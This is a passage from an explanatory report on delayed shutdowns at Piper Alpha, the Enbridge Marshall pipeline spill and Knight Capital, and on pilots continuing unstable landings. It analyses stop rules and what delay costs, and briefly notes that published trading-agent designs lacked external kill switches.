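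At Piper, no realistic restart cost would have justified waiting. Piper produced just under 125,000 barrels a day, worth about £1 million at 1988 prices. Suppose a precautionary stop had cost the neighbouring platforms £2 million in total. Macleod and Richardson put the financial losses from the disaster at about £2 billion, so the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) would have been 0.1%, before counting any of the deaths. Suppose also that, if the neighbours' oil was feeding the fire, stopping it had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the loss. The managers should still have stopped pumping once they thought there was a 1% chance that their oil was feeding the fire.

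The companies running the neighbouring platforms shared in the losses. Occidental ran both Claymore and Piper, and Texaco, which ran Tartan, owned almost a quarter of the Piper venture. Both companies would have gained from a quick stop, but the managers on the spot may still have felt production pressure more strongly than their employers' wider interests.

### The fire pumps on manual

Piper had pumps that were supposed to draw in seawater automatically when a fire started. Staff switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that a pump could not start suddenly and pull a diver towards its intake. This had happened to a diver a few years earlier, and he had survived. Staff disabled the automatic start for a reason that made sense for the task at hand, as the Chernobyl crew did when they disabled protections for their test.

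The precaution was much broader than the danger required. The intakes had grilles, and only divers within about 5 metres were at risk. Other platforms, including Claymore, switched their pumps to manual only when divers were working close to the intakes, and an audit had recommended the same for Piper. But Piper kept its simpler rule, and because divers worked for about 12 hours a day in summer, its pumps were on manual most of the time.

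Once the fire had started, someone had to reach the water pumps to turn them on. Two men put on breathing apparatus and tried, and nobody saw them again. Even with the pumps running, water might not have reached the fire, because the explosion may have broken the main water pipe and scale often blocked the nozzles. Water would not have put out the oil fire, but Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to delay or even prevent the first burst. A delay would have given the neighbouring platforms more time to stop pumping.

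### What changed afterwards

Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one required each operator to write a safety case, a document that identifies an installation's major hazards and justifies the measures for controlling them. Operators therefore had to show that their installations were safe, the burden of proof that NASA's managers had reversed on the eve of the Challenger launch. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The Department also oversaw production, which gave it a conflict of interest.

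Work on the pipelines began before Lord Cullen reported. Regulations in 1989 covered where companies had to put emergency valves on the pipes rising to a platform, and when they needed valves on the seabed. Fitting the new valves was also risky. In April 1989 the Energy Secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that gas had leaked on the Cormorant Alpha platform while workers were installing one (Hansard, 1989).

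Piper's offshore installation manager, the person in charge of the platform, never ordered an evacuation. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land in the smoke, and at least 81 men were sheltering there when the block slid into the sea. All the survivors had climbed down to the water or jumped. Lord Cullen wrote that the manager's job required "a level of command ability which is not a feature of normal management posts".

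Larken, a retired rear admiral whose company trained these managers, explained why that ability was scarce. They spent their working lives keeping production running, and might face a major emergency once or twice in a career, or never. In exercises he repeatedly saw them get drawn into the details of fighting the fire when they should have been deciding what to do next. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the managers of Claymore and Tartan faced the same difficulty. They had only minutes to break their habit of keeping the oil flowing, while their own platforms were working normally.

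## The Enbridge pipeline rupture, 2010: a ten-minute stop rule that was set aside

On 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge split open in a marsh near Marshall, Michigan. Its operators, in a control room in Edmonton, Alberta, did not find out for more than 17 hours, during which they restarted the pumps twice. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, 81% of it during the restarts, and oil ran down a creek into the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms such as headaches and nausea. By October 2011 Enbridge put the cost of the clean-up at about $767 million.

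The managers of the platforms near Piper Alpha kept pumping while they waited for orders. Enbridge's operators didn't need to wait for orders, because the company had a rule for almost exactly the situation they faced. It required them to shut the line down if nobody could explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, spent two years on the case. Most of the times and figures below come from its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release, Marshall, Michigan* (2012). Many details of the phone calls come from an earlier document in the same investigation, *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012).

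### Where the rule came from

In March 1991, another of the company's pipelines broke at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Staff in Edmonton blamed the strange readings on a gap in the oil and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The spill was 1.7 million gallons, about twice the size of the later one at Marshall.

The company then told its regulator that it had adopted a new rule. An operator who could not explain a change in pressure or flow within ten minutes had to shut down the line, isolate it and keep it shut until someone had verified or corrected the problem. By 2010 the limit appeared in several control-room procedures, and staff called it the "10-minute rule".

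### How a leak can look like a gap in the oil

Oil in a pipeline partly vaporises wherever the pressure drops low enough. The vapour forms a pocket that separates the oil on either side. Engineers call this column separation. It usually happens on high ground, often after a shutdown, when oil drains towards lower sections or into storage tanks.

When operators restart a line with a gap in it, the first oil they pump fills the gap. Pressure beyond the gap stays low, and less oil comes out at the far end than goes in. A burst pipe produces the same readings. But operators close a gap by pumping harder until the columns of oil rejoin, which is the worst thing to do to a burst pipe.

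Enbridge's leak-detection software made it even harder to tell a leak from vapour in the line. It calculated how much oil should be flowing through the line and sounded an alarm when the measured flow fell too far short. The calculation assumed the pipe was full of liquid, so the analysts who interpreted the alarms learned not to trust the software when it showed vapour. But a large leak also empties part of the pipe and lets vapour form, so a big enough rupture would set off the alarm and give the analysts their usual reason for dismissing it.

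The control room staff were used to dismissing alarms. One analyst said that three of the five calls he got on a typical shift were due to column separation, and few of the operators and shift leads involved had ever seen a real rupture. But that experience came from Enbridge's whole network. Line 6B, the pipeline that broke, had produced only three alarms attributed to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. Anyone who checked that record would have had good reason to doubt that column separation was the cause this time.

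### Seventeen hours, three shifts

The table gives Michigan time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **First shift, Sunday** | |
| 5:55 p.m. | The operator begins a planned ten-hour shutdown |
| 5:58 | The pipe bursts just downstream of the Marshall pump station, and three alarms appear within seconds |
| 6:03 | The leak-detection alarm sounds |
| 6:05 | An analyst tells the operator that the cause is column separation |
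| **Second shift** | |
| 9:25 | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil |
| 4:04 a.m. Monday | The operator restarts the line |
| 5:03 | He shuts it down again |
| 7:20 | He restarts it a second time |
| 7:52 | He shuts it down |
| **Third shift** | |
| 10:16 | A shift lead asks a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line |
| 11:17 | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek |
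| 11:18 | The control room closes valves on both sides of the break |

The pipe broke while the operator was already stopping the pumps, so he expected odd pressures. The leak alarm cleared within minutes, but it does that after any shutdown, even if the pipe is leaking, because the oil has stopped moving. He and the analyst agreed that the gap in the oil would probably remain until the restart at 4 a.m., and neither looked into the cause.

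The sudden loss of pressure, the automatic shutdown of the Marshall station and the leak alarm were all on Enbridge's list of signs of a leak. Three such signs required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to staff in the field. The shutdown went ahead because it was already scheduled, but nobody made the calls. The operator said he told his replacement about the leak alarm, but the replacement said he heard nothing about it. Enbridge did not require a written handover.

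### How the ten minutes became an hour

The first leak alarm of the restart came at 4:12. At about 4:24 the new operator reported that the ten minutes were up and that there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall. A shift lead and the analyst on duty told him to keep pumping.

Another operator then suggested using a draft procedure that managers had sent round for comment in May. It told staff to estimate how long a known gap would take to fill and to start counting the ten minutes only once that time had passed. Staff had used the draft once before, on a line they knew was partly empty because they had drained it on purpose. This time they were only guessing that the gap was harmless. The draft also called for making the estimate before the restart, but they made it after the original ten minutes had run out.

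A shift lead estimated that filling the pipeline would take about 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for 59. If operators had stopped the pumps at 4:24 and not restarted them, about 150,000 gallons of extra oil would have spilled instead of 683,000, assuming the average pumping rate. The whole spill would have been a little over a third of its actual size.

While the pumps were running, the operator told the terminal at Sarnia, at the far end of the line, that either the pipe had drained badly or "I'm leaking. One of the two." The terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it.

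### The word that allowed a second restart

At 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor and brought the analyst into the call. They had pumped in about 1,600 cubic metres of oil to fill a gap they had estimated at about 600, and only about 270 had come out at the other end. That left some 730 cubic metres, or 190,000 gallons, unaccounted for. The analyst said the oil had gone into filling a long stretch of line at low pressure. The supervisor said it was not usually that much but did not pursue the point.

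He thought they could either treat it as a leak or try again. The shift lead thought they should consult regional management first, so they checked the procedure, which required a senior manager's approval only if the alarm was valid. If the alarm was false, they could resume normal operation. The supervisor asked the analyst which it was, and the analyst replied, "just call it a false alarm".

He had good reason to call the alarm unreliable, since the software does not work properly when there is vapour in the pipe. But that did not mean the alarm was false, because there could still be a leak. The analysts' flowchart did not use the words "valid" and "false". Analysts following it were supposed to report that the software was unreliable and that the decision to start the line belonged to the operator.

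Even if the diagnosis had been right, the approved procedure did not permit the restart. If a gap did not close within ten minutes, staff had to isolate the line and have field workers look for a leak. The supervisor could allow a restart only if the workers found none. Nobody had inspected the line when he told the shift lead to try again.

Keeping the line shut would have cost very little by comparison. Enbridge reported $13.2 million in lost revenue from the accident, which put the line out of service for about two months, or roughly $210,000 a day. If clean-up costs rose in proportion to the oil spilled, the restarts added about $620 million. That puts C/L for a one-day delay at about 0.03%. Customers waiting for oil would also have lost money, but even if that made the delay ten times as expensive, a 0.3% chance of a leak would have justified waiting for an inspection, and the supervisor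 had just named a leak as one of two possibilities.

### Who had the authority and who decided

Enbridge's procedures let the operator shut down a line for any reason he thought was in the interests of safety, and the NTSB found that he could do so without fear of repercussions from the company. He had been an operator for three and a half years, while the analyst had done that job for more than 20 years before becoming an analyst. The analyst was outside the operator's chain of command, however, and had no authority to run the line.

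Enbridge had created the analyst's position in 2008 to judge whether the leak-detection software was working. One veteran operator said the role had since grown into deciding whether to shut down the pipeline. The shift leads saw themselves mainly as managers of people, and operators had no training in reading the software's displays. The supervisor, who outranked everyone on the call, also deferred to the analyst. The NTSB called the analyst the team's de facto leader.

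Each of them also thought somebody else was checking the basic evidence. The operator was running three other pipelines and expected the shift leads and the analyst to have reviewed the pressure records. The analyst later said examining the pressures was the operator's job. One of the shift leads did look at the records, but only as far back as the 4 a.m. restart, ten hours after the sudden drop in pressure at Marshall.

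Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said the case made her think of the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films, according to Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012). The comparison is misleading, because the calls were mostly calm and staff consulted the expert, phoned the supervisor and read out the procedure. It probably felt like careful work to them. The NTSB also did not blame pressure to keep to the delivery schedule in any of its 28 findings.

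After the second attempt failed, the operator and the terminal operator agreed that it looked like a leak and felt wrong, but their shift was ending and they were about to have a few days off.

### Why a stranger found the leak

The operator on the third shift thought the missing volume made no sense. He went back through the data to the original shutdown, saw the pressure drop and told a shift lead. As at Three Mile Island, it helped that the person reviewing the data had not spent the night defending the first diagnosis.

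When the other shift lead asked about sending someone to walk the line, the regional manager in Chicago still suspected a fault in the computer or the instruments. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that people would notice a rupture and smell it. He was willing to let them restart the line.

People had noticed it and had been calling 911 since the previous evening. Firefighters searched the area on Sunday night but found nothing, using a gas detector that was unlikely to pick up oil unless it was very close. When more residents called, dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated. None of this reached Enbridge, so the manager's test could reveal a burst pipe only if someone who had found the oil also knew whose it was and whom to call.

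The NTSB's factual report records a shift lead asking an electrician at the Marshall station whether he had seen anything. The electrician had checked the station and found no oil, but the break was 0.6 miles away. The NTSB was therefore a little too harsh in writing that there was no evidence of control-room staff seeking information from anyone near Marshall.

An employee of Consumers Energy, a utility whose customers had been reporting gas leaks, made the phone call that ended the spill. The control room began closing valves about a minute later. The stopping delay, measured from the leak alarm at 6:03 p.m., was 17 hours and 15 minutes, and control room staff spent nearly all of it deciding what the readings meant.

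### A rule that any explanation could satisfy

The ten-minute rule applied only when staff could not establish a reason for what they saw, so a plausible explanation was enough to keep it from applying, whether or not the explanation was true. The crew in 1991 had the same explanation. A stop rule fails when the people it binds are allowed to decide that its condition has not been met. They are most likely to decide that when they have settled on a wrong diagnosis, which is when they most need the rule.

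Dunn's proposed rule for reactor pumps offers an alternative because it depended on instrument readings rather than a diagnosis. A similar rule for Line 6B might have required the operator to stop if pressure beyond Marshall was still near zero after ten minutes of pumping, and prohibited a restart until someone had inspected the line on foot.

Strict rules can cause needless shutdowns. Analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift in 2010, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Stopping a pipeline for a full inspection each time would have been impractical, and each extra restart could have set off more alarms, so it made sense for Enbridge to let someone screen them. But a rule limited to restarts where the pressure failed to recover would have applied much less often. On Line 6B, even inspecting after every alarm blamed on column separation would have meant only three inspections in the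 previous year.

Staff had also stopped treating ten minutes as a firm limit. One operator told investigators that people were used to exceeding it because refilling a gap often took longer. The NTSB compared this with research on the Challenger accident and concluded that the control room's culture had come to accept not following the procedures. The comparison partly fits because earlier overruns had apparently done no harm. But Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their rules, whereas Enbridge's staff broke an approved rule and used an unapproved draft to justify it.

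After the rupture, Enbridge barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures, gave on-call managers a list of questions to ask and added technical specialists to support the operators. It also removed the control room from the responsibilities of the vice president for customer service, who had been in charge of pipeline scheduling as well. Analysts now had to say whether an alarm was valid, but could no longer suggest a cause or a remedy. This stopped them from proposing restarts, but they still made the judgement that had gone wrong in the 6:35 call. In 2013 Canada's pipeline regulator inspected the control room and ordered Enbridge to deal with problems that were still outstanding (National Energy Board, 2013).

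## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes to stop a trading program

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a stockbroker based in New Jersey, began buying and selling huge numbers of shares that no customer had asked for. It went on for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight survived only through a $400 million rescue that gave new investors most of the company. Some of Knight's staff noticed the problem within minutes, whereas Enbridge's control room staff spent 17 hours deciding what their readings meant. Knight's staff started looking for the cause but still took too long to stop the program.

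The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated Knight. Most of the facts below come from its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which set out the rules Knight had broken. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### How new software switched on an old function

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A program called SMARS, running on eight servers, took large orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An order to buy 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. A program like this has to count the shares it has bought, so that it stops once the customer has all 1,000.

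SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke it, so that if anything switched it on, it would keep sending orders after the customer already had the shares.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. Orders for the program carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined how SMARS handled them. The programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe as long as every server had the new code, which was meant to replace Power Peg. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not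 require anyone to check.

*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account that draws on insiders, gives a more forgivable version. It says one server was down for maintenance, and the script that copied the code skipped that server and reported success. It also gives the number of servers as ten, while the SEC counted eight, so its details may not be reliable.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost $461.1 million, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012). The Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that Knight unsuccessfully asked the SEC to excuse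 it from some of the mistaken trades.

### From the first email to the last order

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error in SMARS |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the unwanted trades begin |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials phone Knight about unusual price swings |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the exchange peaks at about six times its recent average |
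| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

A separate batch of orders, meant for trading before the market opened, triggered the emails. Knight's system sent 97 of them by 9:30, more than one a minute, with the error described as "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who read one carefully could have asked why an error in SMARS involved a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. But Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, nobody used them to find the fault.

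The time of the phone call comes from a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), which also says the exchange called several times before deciding to cut Knight off. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012) also says the exchange stopped the trading, but *The Knight Capital Disaster* implies that the firm used its own kill switch. If the exchange stopped the trading, outsiders ended this accident, as they had ended the Enbridge spill.

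The exchange had little power to act sooner. According to *Trying to Be Nimble*, the authorities traced the trades to Knight within minutes, but most of their safeguards responded to price swings, and the first sign of trouble was a surge in volume. The circuit breakers that halt trading in a single stock also did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the day.

Knight therefore took about 45 minutes to stop the program, measured from the market's opening, 40 minutes from the exchange's call, or two and a quarter hours from the first email. The worst of the trading may have ended a little earlier, because *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) found that volume fell sharply after 9:58.

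### Why nobody disconnected the program

The delay baffled other traders. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Firms like his usually had a single command that halted all trading.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Several systems fed that account, so staff could not tell from its contents which one was at fault. The main monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. It also did not display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know the limit already to realise that Knight had exceeded it.

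Bloomberg News reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says they first suspected new trading algorithms and switched those off, but left the new program for small investors running because it had passed its trial period.

The technicians could have cut off all of Knight's trading without knowing which part was at fault. But Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this and had not told them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without such a rule, they tried to find and fix the fault, as technicians normally do, while SMARS kept trading.

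Knight also had plausible reasons to hesitate before stopping. It was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can always trade. *Why Knight won't be the only one* (Cendrowski, 2012) points out that market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, while other fast traders can stop whenever they sense trouble. The exchange's new program also started that day, and Knight had hurried to be ready for it when some rivals chose to wait. Neither article shows that anyone at Knight weighed these reasons that morning.

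### How long a check was worth making

Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day. The faulty program lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Closing for the whole day would have cost Knight about as much in revenue as the program lost in half a minute.

The first section showed that checking before stopping is better only while the extra damage it allows is smaller than C(1 − p)/p, where C is the cost of stopping and p is the probability that the alarm is real. If damage grows at a steady rate d, the longest check worth making is:

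t = C(1 − p)/(pd)

With the cost of stopping, C, at $4.6 million and d at $10.2 million a minute, this gives:

| Probability that the fault is real | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 27 seconds |
| 90% | 3 seconds |

Knight might also have lost customers by closing, which would make C larger. If that made stopping ten times as expensive, the longest worthwhile check at even odds would still be about four and a half minutes. By 9:35 the account was swelling and the exchange had phoned the staff, so the odds were much worse than even.

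They could not have done this calculation at the time, because they did not know how fast they were losing money. But the firm could have done a rough version in advance and based a rule on it. The rule would have needed to be far stricter than Enbridge's ten-minute limit, which was short enough to prevent most of the oil spill, because at Knight's average rate of loss ten minutes cost $100 million. Software can do its damage faster than people can work out what is wrong, so people who wait for a diagnosis before stopping it will usually stop it too late.

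### The repair that spread the fault

During the 45 minutes, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which made the old code on those servers run Power Peg, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), web engineer John Allspaw defends Knight's staff. He argues that when a system fails just after an update, going back to the last version that worked is an unsurprising thing to try. The old version had worked, but only because no orders had carried the flag.

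Going back to the old code was meant to end the danger but increased it, as the emergency shutdown did at Chernobyl. But Knight's staff had the safer choice of disconnecting the system, which would have worked whatever the cause. Going back to the old code could help only if the new code was to blame and the old code was safe.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "automated rollback" among the controls that the Knight case calls for. But automatically restoring the old code would have repeated the staff's error faster, unless the system also stopped the flagged orders from coming in.

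### The limits that nobody had connected

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end of the morning, the account was at more than 3,000 times the limit.

An automatic stop would not have needed to be very sensitive, and nobody would have had to understand Power Peg for it to work. Suppose Knight had worried about false alarms and set the limit at $200 million instead of $2 million. The program would have stopped after building up about 3% of its final $6.65 billion in positions, which would have taken about 80 seconds at the average rate. If losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

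The SEC found that Knight also lacked:

- a check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders going in
- automatic limits tied to the capital of the whole firm
- a written procedure for installing code on SMARS, including a second person to check it
- written procedures for responding to incidents.

Knight did have controls that applied before orders reached SMARS. When its staff reviewed the firm's safeguards in 2011, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that those worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong.

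Knight knew how to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system to stop quoting as soon as it made a trade, but did not ask whether its other systems needed a similar safeguard.

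Allspaw thinks the SEC's list is a poor guide to why the accident happened. The list compares what Knight did with what the rules required. He also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. Investigators can find ignored warnings before any failure, and he asks whether the 97 emails would look so damning if there had been only one email, or 10,000. He would rather know whether the recipients had seen such messages before, whether they trusted them, and why the technician was confident that every server had the new code.

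He is right about the emails and the repair, where the staff's behaviour looks much worse now than it could have at the time. His argument is weaker on the financial limits. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that would block orders once they exceeded a preset amount of capital. The rule applied to Knight well before the accident, so it didn't take hindsight to see that the firm needed these controls.

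### What automatic stops can cost

Written procedures alone might not have been fast enough. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that took reliability unusually seriously. In 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables that the firm used to monitor its trading program in the United States. Staff followed a prepared procedure, decided that their backup monitoring was not good enough and used the kill switch, even though the program was trading normally. This took them almost 30 minutes. They would probably have moved faster if they had been losing money, but Min and Borch conclude that such firms may need extensive automation as well as good procedures.

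Automatic stops can do harm when many firms use them at once. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. Many trading programs paused automatically because prices were falling too fast or their data looked unreliable. Each pause was prudent for the individual firm, but together they removed buyers from a falling market. Regulators thought the pauses caused by bad data were not a dominant factor, though later researchers have challenged that. Disconnecting Knight carried much less of this risk, because only one firm was malfunctioning and its own orders were causing the disruption.

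Two months after the accident, the SEC held a meeting on market technology. One proposal, reported by Markets Media, was for exchanges to cut off a broker automatically once its trading volume passed a set threshold. Experts generally liked the idea but did not want the switch to trigger too easily. A Nasdaq executive warned against treating it as a "big red easy button", according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012). SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* records that panellists also wanted thorough communication and time for an explanation before a cut-off. Such a delay would prevent some needless stops, but when an exchange phoned Knight for an explanation, Knight's staff didn't have one.

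*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined published designs for trading agents built on language models and found none that described order limits or kill switches outside the model. An independent check on outgoing orders would still work if the model failed, but a limit inside the model may fail along with it.

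## Unstable aircraft landings: how often crews stop when the rules tell them to

The accidents described so far are well known because they ended badly, so we can learn little from them about how often people fail to stop when they should. Airline landings are better evidence because aircraft record flight data and the rules define exactly when a crew must give up a landing. The rules require this in 3.5 to 4% of approaches, but crews land anyway in about 97% of those cases, almost always safely.

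Those figures come from *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. Blajev and Curtis wanted to know why crews ignore a rule meant to prevent the most common kind of accident.

### When a crew must give up a landing

An airliner should be flying steadily towards the runway, at the right speed and with its wheels and flaps down, well before it arrives. Pilots call this a stabilized approach. Each airline sets its own limits. Typical ones appear in a study by researchers at NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*:

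| What the crew checks | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Speed | From 5 knots below the reference landing speed to 10 or 20 above it |
| Path | Within about one mark of centre on the cockpit's guidance display |
| Descent | No faster than 1,000 feet a minute |
| Engines | Above idle, at a setting that suits the approach |
| Configuration | Wheels down and flaps set for landing |

Flight Safety Foundation guidelines apply the limits from 1,000 feet above the airport down to landing in cloud or poor visibility, and from 500 feet in clear weather. A crew that is outside the limits below that height must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft at 500 feet is about 43 seconds from the ground.

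Crews rarely obey this rule, even though it is better than most of the stop rules in the earlier cases. Like Dunn's proposed rule for reactor pumps, it depends on instrument readings, so a pilot who is 30 knots too fast has to go around whatever the reason. Both pilots can see the instruments, they need nobody's permission, and a go-around usually just uses some fuel and causes a short delay.

### How good the 97% figure is

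Blajev and Curtis took the figure from earlier studies, which found that 95 to 97% of crews in an unstable approach continued to land. Organisations that track compliance told them much the same off the record. A separate analysis of almost 500,000 flights found 2.9 go-arounds per thousand approaches for all reasons, including instructions from air traffic control. If 35 approaches per thousand were unstable, and every go-around followed one of them, compliance would still have been only about 8%.

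However, a couple of airlines said their crews complied nearly 100% of the time, so it is possible to follow the rule.

Compliance has shown little sign of improvement since. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* reports that airlines have made unstable approaches less common, but the Foundation's later material still repeats the 3% compliance rate. *Recommendations for Accident Prevention*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists pilots not following the go-around rules among the problems experts identified after unstable approaches rose in 2020.

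IATA's accident figures are harder to interpret. Unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. IATA's *Runway Safety* gives 16% for 2012 to 2016, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of landing accidents or of all accidents. The rate rose sharply if it is a share of landing accidents. But landing accidents were 61% of the total, so 16% of all accidents would be about 26% of landing accidents, the same as in the later period.

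### How many accidents a go-around could prevent

The Foundation's most quoted estimate is that going around could have prevented 54% of all accidents. According to AIN's *Study Too Many Pilots Continue Unstabilized Approaches* (2013), 65% of accidents in 2011 happened during approach or landing, and analysts judged 83% of those preventable. Multiplying the two percentages gives 54%.

The 83% figure is uncertain. In their summary, Blajev and Curtis attribute it to a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. Excursions were a third of all accidents, so if the figure applies only to them, the estimate falls to about 27%. Elsewhere, Blajev and Curtis cite an analysis that found more than 80% of all landing accidents preventable, though they accept that such judgements are somewhat subjective. About half of the landing excursions followed approaches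 that were stable until the landing itself. A check at 500 feet would have missed those, and the crew would have needed to go around in the last few seconds.

### Why breaking the rule nearly always works

IATA's figures imply about 1.4 accidents of all kinds per million flights. If 65% happen during approach or landing, and unstable approaches contribute to 26% of those, then they contribute to roughly one accident every four million flights. Crews continue about 36,000 unstable approaches per million flights, so the chance that any one of them ends in an accident is around 1 in 150,000.

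At these rates, a pilot who made 15,000 landings in a career would continue about 540 unstable approaches, and more than 99% of such pilots would never have an accident as a result. The operator in the first section who ignored every alarm for ten years had a much less reassuring record.

On average, the pilots may be right to land. Suppose a go-around costs $2,000 in fuel and delay. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 150,000, going around is worth it only if an accident would cost more than $300 million. A crash that killed everyone on board could easily cost that much, but many landing accidents do far less harm.

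But the risk varies a lot. A slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway is much safer than the same approach to a short, wet one with a tailwind. Crews don't seem to pick out the few really dangerous approaches and abandon those, though a 3% compliance rate might be defensible if they did. A Foundation task force examined 76 landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that crews had started a go-around in only 17% of them.

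### What pilots said about their decisions

The Presage Group, which carried out the psychological research for the Foundation, surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach. In the previous five years, about half had both gone around from an unstable approach and continued one to landing. The researchers randomly chose which kind of event each of these pilots would describe, so any difference between the two was less likely to reflect only how cautious the pilots were.

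| Pilots who had done both | Recalling a go-around | Recalling a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Agreed with company policy (1 to 6) | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Felt company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Thought they had made the right decision (1 to 6) | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Reported wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Reported a contaminated runway, such as a wet or icy one | 12% | 6% |

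Before the decision, crews who continued and crews who went around differed most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Kevin Hiatt, then the Foundation's president, told AIN that crews often continue "because the pilot has enough confidence in the airplane or the situation". Past landings give pilots plenty of reason for confidence, and most of those who had continued said this landing was normal too.

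Presage concluded that the pilots who landed had been less aware of what was going on. That may be partly true, but they also reported less wind shear and fewer slippery runways, so some probably saw less danger because there was less. The pilots were also recalling events from about three years earlier, on average, and knew how they had ended.

Production pressure seems to have played a small part. Pilots in both groups reported little pressure from their company, and only about 5% said it reprimanded pilots for going around. Those who had landed reported slightly more pressure from other pilots than the other group did.

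Many pilots thought the limits were too strict. They felt they should be on the right path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and descent rate at around 500. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*, a pilot who broke the rule because he was still finishing a turn describes landing anyway, knowing he would be stable by 400 feet. He thinks most pilots continue because they don't find the rules credible. In the survey, however, pilots in both groups mildly agreed with their company's policy. Doubts about the rules may explain why pilots routinely ignore them, but not why a pilot goes around one day and lands on another.

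What the other pilot says may matter more. Fewer than half of the pilots who continued an unstable approach had discussed going around. Among pilots describing a go-around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who described continuing. Many cockpit procedures require a call only when something is wrong, so silence can mean that the approach is fine, that the other pilot hasn't noticed the problem, or that a junior first officer doesn't want to challenge the captain. Blajev and Curtis recommend a call on every approach, made by the pilot who is not responsible for the decision. If the approach is unstable, that pilot would repeat the warning every 100 feet and finally call for a go-around. They also recommend automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective remedy.

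### What managers did not know

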